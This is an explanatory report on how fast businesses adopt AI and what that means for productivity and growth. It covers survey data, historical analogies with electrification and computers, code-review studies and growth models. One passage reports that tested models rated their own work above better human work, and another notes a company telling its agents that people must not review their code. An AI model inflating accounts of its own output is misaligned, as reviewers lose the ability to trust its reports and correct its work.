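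The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, using a sample of 1.2 million. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the past two weeks, and about 10% said so by late 2025. The Bureau had been asking about AI used in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about AI used in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could now count as a user without changing how it used AI.

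The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The change seems to have had little effect on reported use, which was 24.6% just before it and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two surveys, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

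Other sources give much higher numbers. Ramp, which handles business spending, counts a customer as an adopter if it pays for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's index with the Census and with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia.

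| Source | Who, and what counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | American employers of every size; any use in the past two weeks | 25% (October 2026) |
| Ramp | More than 85,000 American businesses; a payment for AI that month | 56% (September 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives in four countries; the firm actively uses AI | 69% (early 2026) |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries; regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% (May and June 2026) |

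Company size explains much of the range. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, whereas 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. A large firm is also more likely to have at least one department that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI around the end of 2025. A firm can also count as an adopter even if it uses AI very little. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

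Even the ranking of industries by AI adoption depends on how adoption is measured. In the Census data, health care and social assistance is ahead of the average business, at 27.6% in early October. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) places it behind manufacturing and retail in Ramp's payment data. Payment data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, and many clinics may use AI in those ways.

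### What a better model can and can't change

In Bick and colleagues' simple model of adoption, a worker uses AI for a task only if the gain in productivity exceeds that worker's cost of adopting it. The cost includes learning to use the tool and any rules about confidential data. The adoption rate for a task is then

adoption rate = share of workers whose cost is below the gain

Suppose 40 of 100 clerks would use AI if it made them at least 10% more productive, 30 would want a gain of at least 30%, and the other 30 aren't allowed to use it. A model that raises the gain from 20% to 40% increases adoption from 40 clerks to 70. The next model could double the gain again without adding any users. Better models speed adoption when many people are waiting for something good enough, but not when the remaining people face some other obstacle.

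How much people use AI is only loosely related to what it could do for them. Researchers have scored occupations by how much AI could help with their tasks, and these scores explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption, depending on which score is used. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, which Bick and colleagues think may reflect modest technical skills and rules on compliance and privacy. Workers with a lot of autonomy tend to use it more than predicted. No task in the survey had an adoption rate above 70%, so even people doing very similar work make different choices.

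The Remote Labor Index measures progress toward a much deeper kind of adoption, in which AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

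A client might gain from this even though most projects still fail. Suppose the client tries AI first, checks the result and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. With the freelancer's fee set at 1, the average cost is

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)

where *a* is the cost of the AI, *c* the cost of checking and *p* the chance of success. AI is worth trying when *p* is greater than *a* + *c*. If the AI costs 2% of the fee and checking costs 10%, the client loses money at a success rate of 2.5%, but saves 29% at 41.3%. In one year, capability would have removed the barrier entirely. For work that takes half as long to check as to do, such as a financial audit, even 41.3% is too low.

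Checking still takes a lot of effort, partly because benchmark scores are a poor guide to real work. In Hong's November 2026 test on Epoch AI's own work, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when people graded it against the standard for employees, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models did best on an analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models reached a contractor's level. In research, they reused existing ideas, stopped at first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so a firm couldn't safely leave the checking to them. To find out which model suits a particular job, a buyer has to try the models on it, which takes time however good they are.

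AI is also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. An insurer asking one such question about each of a million claims would have paid $300,000 at the first price and $400 at the second. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day already pays little or nothing, so cheaper AI mainly makes high-volume, automated uses affordable. Surveys that count people can easily miss those uses.

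### Whether adoption has sped up

The Census data offer some support for the idea that better models speed adoption. In three-survey averages, which reduce noise, the share of businesses using AI rose by 2.3 percentage points in the 20 weeks to mid-April 2026 and by 4.4 points in the next 22 weeks. The average weekly increase was about three quarters larger in the second period. Adoption often follows an S-curve, which steepens until the halfway point, but an ordinary S-curve would have steepened by only about an eighth at these levels.

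Capabilities were also rising very quickly in 2026, so the timing fits the pace-first view, but it also fits explanations based on falling prices, better products and pressure from competitors. Allen suggests that managers may also now feel they ought to report using AI. A slowdown in the same survey has misled people before. Willison recalls a widely shared chart from September 2025 that appeared to show adoption falling at large companies, but by October 2026, about 40% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI in some function, up from 30% in February.

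Another test is whether adoption exceeds businesses' expectations, as it should if new models are removing barriers that managers thought would last. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, summarised by TechInformed, found that just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the expected share was between 20% and 23% in surveys from December to early May. By early October the actual share was 24.6%, so adoption may have begun to slightly exceed expectations.

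The survey of workers can't establish whether better models speed adoption. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, use rose by 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points in each quarter of the year to spring 2026. Each round covers about 3,500 workers, so chance alone could shift a quarterly change by more than two points in either direction. Even if a model doubled adoption growth for three months, the effect might not be visible in the data.

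Differences between employers suggest that model capability only partly explains adoption. Firms in Europe and the United States can buy largely the same models, yet *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps in adoption between them. Differences in workers and firms account for an important share of the gaps, and adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use. In the August 2024 survey, 83% of workers whose employer encouraged AI used it, compared with 7% of those who reported no encouragement. Some employers probably began encouraging AI because their staff already used it, so encouragement can't account for the whole difference.

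Comparing changes in adoption across tasks would give better evidence. Suppose a new model is much better at spreadsheets but no better at drafting letters. If use for spreadsheets rises by 12 points over the next six months and use for letters rises by 5, the improvement may account for the 7-point difference. Bick and colleagues have collected data on individual tasks since August 2025, and the ranking of tasks by adoption was fairly stable through May 2026. This is weak evidence against a strong effect of capability, although the ranking would also be stable if models improved most at the tasks people already used them for.

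Surveys could also regularly ask people who don't use AI for a task why they don't. If fewer people said that AI wasn't good enough, but just as many said that their employer didn't allow it, better models would be removing the first barrier but not the second.

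## What earlier general-purpose technologies suggest about delay

A firm can adopt a technology years before gaining much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is electricity, a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that people use across the economy and that prompts further inventions. The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which compared the slow gains from computers with those from electric motors in American factories. Whether AI will take as long depends on what caused the earlier delays.

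### Three ways to run a factory on electricity

A 19th-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

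| Method | What changed | When factories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Line shaft drive | A motor replaced the steam engine, but the shafts and belts stayed | From about 1883; uncommon by 1918 |
| Group drive | Each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines | From the early 1890s; common until after the First World War |
| Unit drive | Each machine had its own motor | A few factories before 1900; the most common method in the 1920s |

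Replacing the engine changed little on the factory floor. At a textile mill in Connecticut in 1895, a single motor in the basement, near the old steam engines, drove 1,200 looms through the same kind of shafts and belts. Group drive let a factory switch off idle sections, which typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so even the largest of these savings reduced total cost by

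25% × 3% = 0.75%

Unit drive was worth far more than the fuel it saved because managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also use overhead cranes where the shafts had been and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901, manufacturers were already reporting that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These estimates came from enthusiasts, but the reported gains were many times the saving on fuel.

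Engineers therefore knew about the larger gain some 20 years before most factories had it. Factories waited partly because toolmakers had to redesign their machines. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to unit drive. Cheap electricity was also scarce. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories still ran on power the factories generated themselves. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give most weight to a third reason, that it didn't pay to scrap old factories that still worked. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

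The gains then came quickly. *Total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, had grown by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright credit higher wages as well as electricity, because wages gave employers a new reason to use labour carefully just as the new factories made it possible. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50–70% higher than a decade earlier.

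Countries that electrified later did so faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as much as American ones. David and Wright think a latecomer can copy a working method without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. If so, the first firms to reorganise around AI may take much longer than those that follow. Britain still gained less from electrification than America did. Its manufacturing productivity grew only 1.9% a year between the wars, and David and Wright attribute the gap partly to differences in schooling and management.

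### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Some economists blamed poor statistics for this *Solow paradox*, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers.

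David thought it was too early to expect computers to raise productivity growth much. By the late 1980s, computers' share of the services firms got from their equipment was about the same as electric motors' share of factory power around 1900. A cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has spread more than halfway. Many companies were also paying for two systems because they had bought personal computers while keeping their mainframes, much as factories had attached electric motors to old shafts. Some benefits, such as being able to book a flight by telephone at any hour, never entered the statistics.

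Growth in output per hour had recovered to around 2% a year when David wrote this. Many economists still suspected that the upturn was temporary, while David thought it was likely, but not guaranteed, to last.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business takes time that its staff could have spent making things to sell. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how this distorts official figures. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology invest in intangible assets, such as new procedures and trained staff, which national accounts measure badly. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error looks like a J.

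Suppose a firm makes 100 units of goods a year. In the second year it diverts 5 units' worth of work to redesigning its processes. In the third year, with the same staff and machines, it makes 110.

| Year | Output in the statistics | Output including the redesign | Measured change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 95 | 95 + 5 = 100 | −5% | 0% |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | +16% | +10% |

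In year 2, statisticians record a fall even though the firm is producing as much as before. In year 3, they count the recovery from that false fall as growth. They also don't count the redesign as an input. If an asset worth 5 normally earns 1 a year, then 1 of the 10 extra units is an ordinary return on the investment, and productivity has risen by about 9%.

The error in the level of output disappears once the firm stops redesigning. But when firms across the economy keep investing in this way, the official level can stay too low for decades. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. In 2018 they found that AI's contribution to the error was small but growing.

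The J-curve makes national productivity a poor test of either view of AI. Weak growth in a given year could mean that AI isn't helping, or that firms are reorganising around it. Strong growth could come from work firms did years earlier. A firm whose redesign fails also produces less at first, but never gets the later gain. To tell these cases apart, economists would need to know what firms spent on reorganisation and whether it worked.

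### Early losses at American manufacturers

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the productivity J-curve inside businesses, using Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and other official data. A plant one standard deviation higher on the paper's index of AI use had total factor productivity 1.33% lower than a similar plant. A second method gave a loss of about 44%, but that estimate applies to businesses that adopted AI only because they happened to have the skills for it, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider it typical.

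The early adopters that survived grew faster later on. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs. Among younger plants, it was also associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker.

The initial losses were mostly real, unlike the fall from 100 to 95 in the example. Plants that adopted AI built up more inventory and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

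This is good evidence that AI can hurt a business before it helps, but weaker evidence about how long the harm lasts. McElheran and colleagues couldn't determine when gains overtook losses, and their later growth figures leave out firms that failed, so they overstate the growth that adopters as a group could expect. The surveys also predate ChatGPT, so they cover older kinds of AI, such as systems that inspect products for defects.

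### More code than software

Programming should show the shortest delay, because AI is unusually good at it and most programs need no regulator's approval. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double, within a year, the number of code changes they completed each month. The company did not limit their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers.

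The company reached the target in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more changes when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. After allowing for everything that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues estimated that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. They couldn't tell how much of the gain came from practice and how much from better models. When they tested a made-up model release date, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

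Reviewing the code then became the bottleneck. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the company gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, but that measure misses many defects, and the study doesn't establish what the extra code was worth.

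Programmers disagree about whether this reorganisation is sensible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the obstacle to the promised gains, and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, tells its AI agents that people must not review the code.

A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), covered both coding and finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. But developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. App stores gained a moderate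 number of new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a *weak-link* model, in which human work and AI's work can barely replace each other. They put the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. If coding and all the other work start out equally important, that value gives

releases = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × other work⁻³)^(−1/3)

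With 2.8 times as much coding and the same amount of other work, releases rise by 24%, and with unlimited coding they would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why a model that is even better at coding might hardly increase releases.

The two studies are compatible, because a company can double its code changes without doubling what its customers receive. The 30% figure may be too low as a measure of output if each release now contains more. App use is an even rougher measure, since people have limited time to spend on their phones, however good the apps are.

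### How AI differs from the electric motor

Factories had to wait for power stations and cables, but offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI. One of the main causes of the earlier delay is therefore largely missing.

AI can also help with its own installation, which an electric motor couldn't do. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them for free, much as OpenAI now sends engineers to its customers. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, within months AI took over much of the checking that AI-written code had created. This supports the pace-first view, although the company didn't need anyone else's permission to make the change, as a hospital would.

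AI will keep changing while firms adapt to it, which could shorten or lengthen the delay. A firm might spend six months building a process to catch a model's false citations, only for the next model to make the process unnecessary. Firms that start later avoid that work, but this gives every firm a reason to wait. David saw a similar problem with personal computers, where constant new software features kept workers from settling into efficient routines.

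Prices differ even more. The economist Jack Triplett argued in 1998 that computing had become cheaper so much faster than electricity that the timing of one was no guide to the other. David replied that the price of computer services, after inflation, fell by only 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, while that of electricity fell by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920. That reply wouldn't work for AI, because Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, or by 92%. David also replied that the speed of change depended on how hard it was to alter the rest of the factory, and this point still applies. Cheaper power alone could save very little when fuel was at most 3% of costs.

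### Obstacles that remain

Old ways of working delay the gains from AI much as old factories delayed the gains from electricity. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in code repositories that a company had started since 2022. In older repositories the gain was 12%, small enough to be due to chance. Older plants also did worst in McElheran and colleagues' study of manufacturing. New organisations may therefore gain from AI first, and the delay for the whole economy may depend on how quickly they can replace old ones. Hospitals and courts are harder to replace than software projects, which a company can start in a day.

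Liability may be a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for electricity. Many factories paid lower fire insurance premiums after they installed group drive, because they no longer needed holes for belts in the floors and walls, and fire could spread through those holes. A firm that lets AI act without human review may face a new risk, since someone has to pay if code that no one reviewed fails. Managers also have to decide how far to trust a system whose mistakes are harder to predict than a motor's.

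### Why past cases don't give a date

David warned against using electrification to predict even how fast computers would spread. The path of a general-purpose technology depends on later business decisions and public policy, so similar early figures for two technologies may be a coincidence. If American immigration had continued after 1914, for example, wages might have stayed lower and factory owners might have waited longer to rebuild.

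There are also very few cases, and they don't all follow one pattern. When American factories switched from water power to steam in the 19th century, they kept their shafts, belts and layouts. Devine notes that factories chose steam mainly for its direct cost and its availability in more places and seasons. Someone who took steam as the model for AI would expect much less reorganisation than someone who took electricity.

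Even with electricity as the only model, the projected date depends on how AI use is measured. About 25% of American businesses used AI in October 2026, which matches the motor's share of factory power in 1909. Motors passed 50% within the next ten years, which would put the equivalent point for AI in about 2036. But AI assisted only 6.3% of working hours in spring 2026, which matches the motor's share in about 1900 and moves the date to the mid-2040s. Neither AI figure is quite equivalent to a share of factory power, so the comparison can't settle which date is better.

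## Economic growth estimates under fast capability and under slow adoption

Another way to estimate AI's effect on growth is to list the tasks people do at work and calculate what would happen if AI did some of them. Published results range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to more than 20. They differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about which tasks AI can do, how soon firms will give those tasks to AI, and how much the remaining tasks will limit output.

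### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". If a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy saves 0.1%. Adding up all such tasks gives

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would affect 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their value, and reduce their cost by an average of 14.4%:

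4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Spread over ten years, that is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) splits the formula into four inputs. AI could significantly speed up tasks worth 19.9% of GDP, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks. It would cut labour costs on the tasks where it is used by 27%, and labour makes up 57% of the value of that work. Multiplying these inputs gives 0.7%, close to Acemoglu's result.

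The exposure and cost-saving figures depend on what AI can do, while the 23% is an assumption about adoption. That figure comes from a study of computer vision, which found that American firms would profit from using AI for only 23% of the suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu's estimate keeps that share constant for a decade, as if AI would not get cheaper.

### Changing one input at a time

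Aghion and Bunel replaced three of the inputs with values based on their own reading of the evidence. The table shows how much each replacement changes the estimate.

| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Tasks that AI could speed up | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
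| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| All three | – | – | 6.8% |

No single change raises the gain much above 2%, but together the changes raise it almost tenfold, to 0.68 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel get 1.24 points a year with the highest values they found in the literature.

Some of these replacements are better supported than others. The 60% comes from a study of workers' abilities that didn't measure the tasks' share of GDP. The 50% assumes that computing costs fall by 22% a year. If they halved every year, the profitable share would reach about 80%. Epoch AI later estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, which suggests that even 80% could be too low, although firms also pay to install AI and check its work. The 40% includes a study of programmers that Acemoglu left out because it tested only one narrow task.

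Estimates based on more recent data are also higher. *AI Economics* (2026) describes a calculation that applies the same accounting to records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. The estimated gain is 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year.

But the method can't produce explosive growth. Even if AI did every task in the economy at no cost, the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and it leaves out feedback from growth to further growth. Aghion and Bunel therefore expect the gains to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. Their estimate excludes that effect and the harm that a few dominant suppliers of data and computing power could do by keeping out competitors.

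*Contra Acemoglu on AI* also starts from the ways AI could raise productivity. AI can take over tasks such as simple writing and translation, and it can make people better at the tasks they keep. For example, a doctor who gets a reliable summary of a patient's history might save reading time and make a better diagnosis. A formula that counts only the savings from cheaper tasks can leave out the value of the better diagnosis.

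### When one slow task limits output

Large improvements in some tasks can leave others as bottlenecks. Economists often show this with two equally important tasks, combined by a harmonic mean:

output = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the amounts of each task that get done. If both are 1, output is 1. If AI makes the first task ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes it infinitely productive, output only doubles.

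Most of the gain from automating work comes from the last few tasks. If people keep doing the remaining tasks as before, automating 90% of tasks raises output at most tenfold, while automating 99% can raise it a hundredfold. The growth economist Charles Jones calls these remaining tasks "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that we have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

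This is a ceiling on how much the economy can produce, which it can approach quickly or slowly. Doubling output within ten years would require growth of 7.2% a year, more than three times the American economy's growth rate of about 2% over the past 150 years. Doubling it over 40 years would add only 1.7% a year. The speed of adoption can therefore make a large difference to growth even when the ceiling is low.

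The ceiling itself disappears if AI learns to do the second task too. It also rises if workers change jobs. Suppose one worker does each task and AI takes over the first completely. If the worker it replaces joins the other, *b* rises to 2 and output reaches 4 instead of 2. Finally, the ceiling depends on how badly people need the slow task. If they can partly replace it with more of the fast one, a geometric mean may describe the economy better:

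output = √(*a* × *b*)

Making the first task 100 times as productive then raises output tenfold, and further improvements keep raising it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that, for any given task, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, whose productivity grows slowly, to machines, whose productivity grows rapidly. According to a summary of their talk at Princeton (2026), this shift accounts for around half of past economic growth.

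Economists who accept that weak links limit growth don't necessarily expect it to be slow, and their forecasts vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites one result in which AI makes output only 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. In the economists' fastest scenario, called "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the regular doubling of chip performance, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also accepts weak links but expects growth of at least 30% by then, largely because it assumes that automation will happen sooner.

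Jones also argues that weak links may speed up AI's risks while slowing its benefits. Someone who wants to damage a chain only has to break one link, so a criminal with an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering could do great harm by hacking the financial system. Low growth forecasts are therefore poor evidence against the pace-first view's warnings about security.

### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

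In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) make capability the driving variable. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. An automation index marks the most complex task that machines can do, and it rises exponentially at a rate fixed in advance. Their scenarios differ in how many tasks lie just beyond the index and whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit.

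| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year, machines take over 1% of the tasks that people still do | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

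Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual. In both AGI scenarios, growth eventually reaches 18% a year because the economy can expand by building more machines, without needing more workers. Wages collapse because a worker can't earn more than the machine that could do the same job. They can collapse even before full automation if displaced workers crowd into the few remaining tasks.

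The 18% comes from a short formula:

long-run growth = (*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η*

In Korinek and Suh's model, annual economic growth is (*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η* once machines can do everything. *A* is how much a unit of capital then produces each year, *ρ* measures people's impatience to consume, *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year, and *η* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. Their values give (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18, or 18% growth. If *A* were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%.

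The speed of AI progress doesn't appear in this formula. In the model, faster progress brings the boom and the wage collapse forward, but the size of the boom depends on how productive the machines are and how much people save. The supply of machines also matters. In an example with equal amounts of capital and labour, automating everything only doubles output, but with ten times as much capital as labour, it raises output elevenfold.

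Adoption plays a small part in these scenarios. Firms use machines for a task as soon as machines can do it and are cheaper, so the only delay is the time it takes to build enough of them. Korinek and Suh also consider a society that reserves some jobs for people, such as judges and priests. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even after machines could do everything. Slower automation can also benefit workers, but society gives up a growing share of output. These choices are not part of the main simulations, but they mean that a legislature could determine which wage scenario occurs.

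The model leaves out two factors that have opposite effects on growth and wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, growth eventually stops, and wages fall even under business as usual. If AI automates research as well as production, output can grow faster and faster, and wages rise with it.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the pace of AI progress doesn't respond to the economy, but in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) it depends on investment. Spending on AI raises *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing power with improvements in chips and algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for each one. This raises output, so the economy can spend more on AI.

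This feedback produces very fast growth. According to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the default scenario. That growth requires an immediate and large increase in AI spending. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that devoting 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development is unrealistic. That is more than 40 times what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested in 2025. The default scenario also assumes that software alone can replace people at every task, although many tasks would need robots. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as predictions.

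Users can add obstacles to a model run. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes one in which investors are uncertain about AI, companies don't capture all the benefits of their research, and workers who lose a task to AI never move to another. In that run, the world economy still grows by 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

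But these obstacles mostly affect investment and the supply of labour. GATE includes the cost of rapidly expanding chip production, but not regulators, lawsuits or reluctant managers. *On not feeling the AGI* objects that the model leaves out what people most need to know if AI doesn't take off. The 12% result therefore shows that growth can continue despite several economic obstacles, but it doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow institutions. GATE doesn't calculate wages either, because a single imaginary planner makes all the decisions and there is no labour market. It also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which may lower its growth figures.

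A newer model also assumes very fast adoption, as well as very capable AI, in its extreme scenario. In a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) compare three scenarios for 2026 to 2030. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 in the modest scenario, while growth reaches 15% a year in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI *performs* almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In spring 2026, AI assisted only 6.3% of American working hours, and assisting with work is much less than performing it.

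### Official forecasts

Official forecasts are far closer to Aghion and Bunel's range than to GATE's. In 2025, the OECD estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in countries where AI can help with a large share of work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university research group, that AI will raise American GDP by just 1.5% in total by 2035.

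Karger and colleagues also collected nine forecasts of overall US economic growth for 2025 to 2029. Eight, including those from the Federal Reserve, the IMF, the OECD and the Congressional Budget Office, are between 1.9% and 2.1% a year. The ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. These forecasts reflect the effects of an ageing population and trade disputes as well as AI, so readers can't tell from them how much growth each forecaster attributes to AI.

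Differences in investment may explain why growth estimates vary between regions that can buy the same models. The economist Jonathan Haskel and a co-author looked at trends in spending on software, data and other intangible assets. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation* reports their central estimate that AI will raise annual labour productivity growth by as much as 1 percentage point in the United States but only about 0.3 points in Europe.

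### How much economists think pace matters

Karger and colleagues tested the importance claim more directly than any of these models can. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast American economic growth if AI progress by 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. The instructions explained that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or integration difficulties could delay its use. The survey therefore allows for fast capability with slow adoption, the combination missing from GO-Science's scenarios.

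| Group | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist expected growth of 2.0% a year to 2030 if AI progress was slow, only 1.3 points less than if it was rapid. But small differences in growth compound, and the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under the economists' rapid forecast than under their all-things-considered forecast. Still, no group's median was close to 15% or 20% a year.

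The earlier forecasts are a weak test, because the rapid scenario's capabilities might not arrive until 2030, after the period they cover. The later forecasts allow nearly two decades for adoption. Economists most often cited slow diffusion as the reason for modest growth, but they also expected AI to assist 62% of working hours by 2050 if progress was rapid, compared with 25% if it was slow. They evidently think even heavy use of AI would raise growth only modestly, so slow adoption can't be their whole explanation. They must also expect bottlenecks or other pressures, such as an ageing population, to hold growth down.

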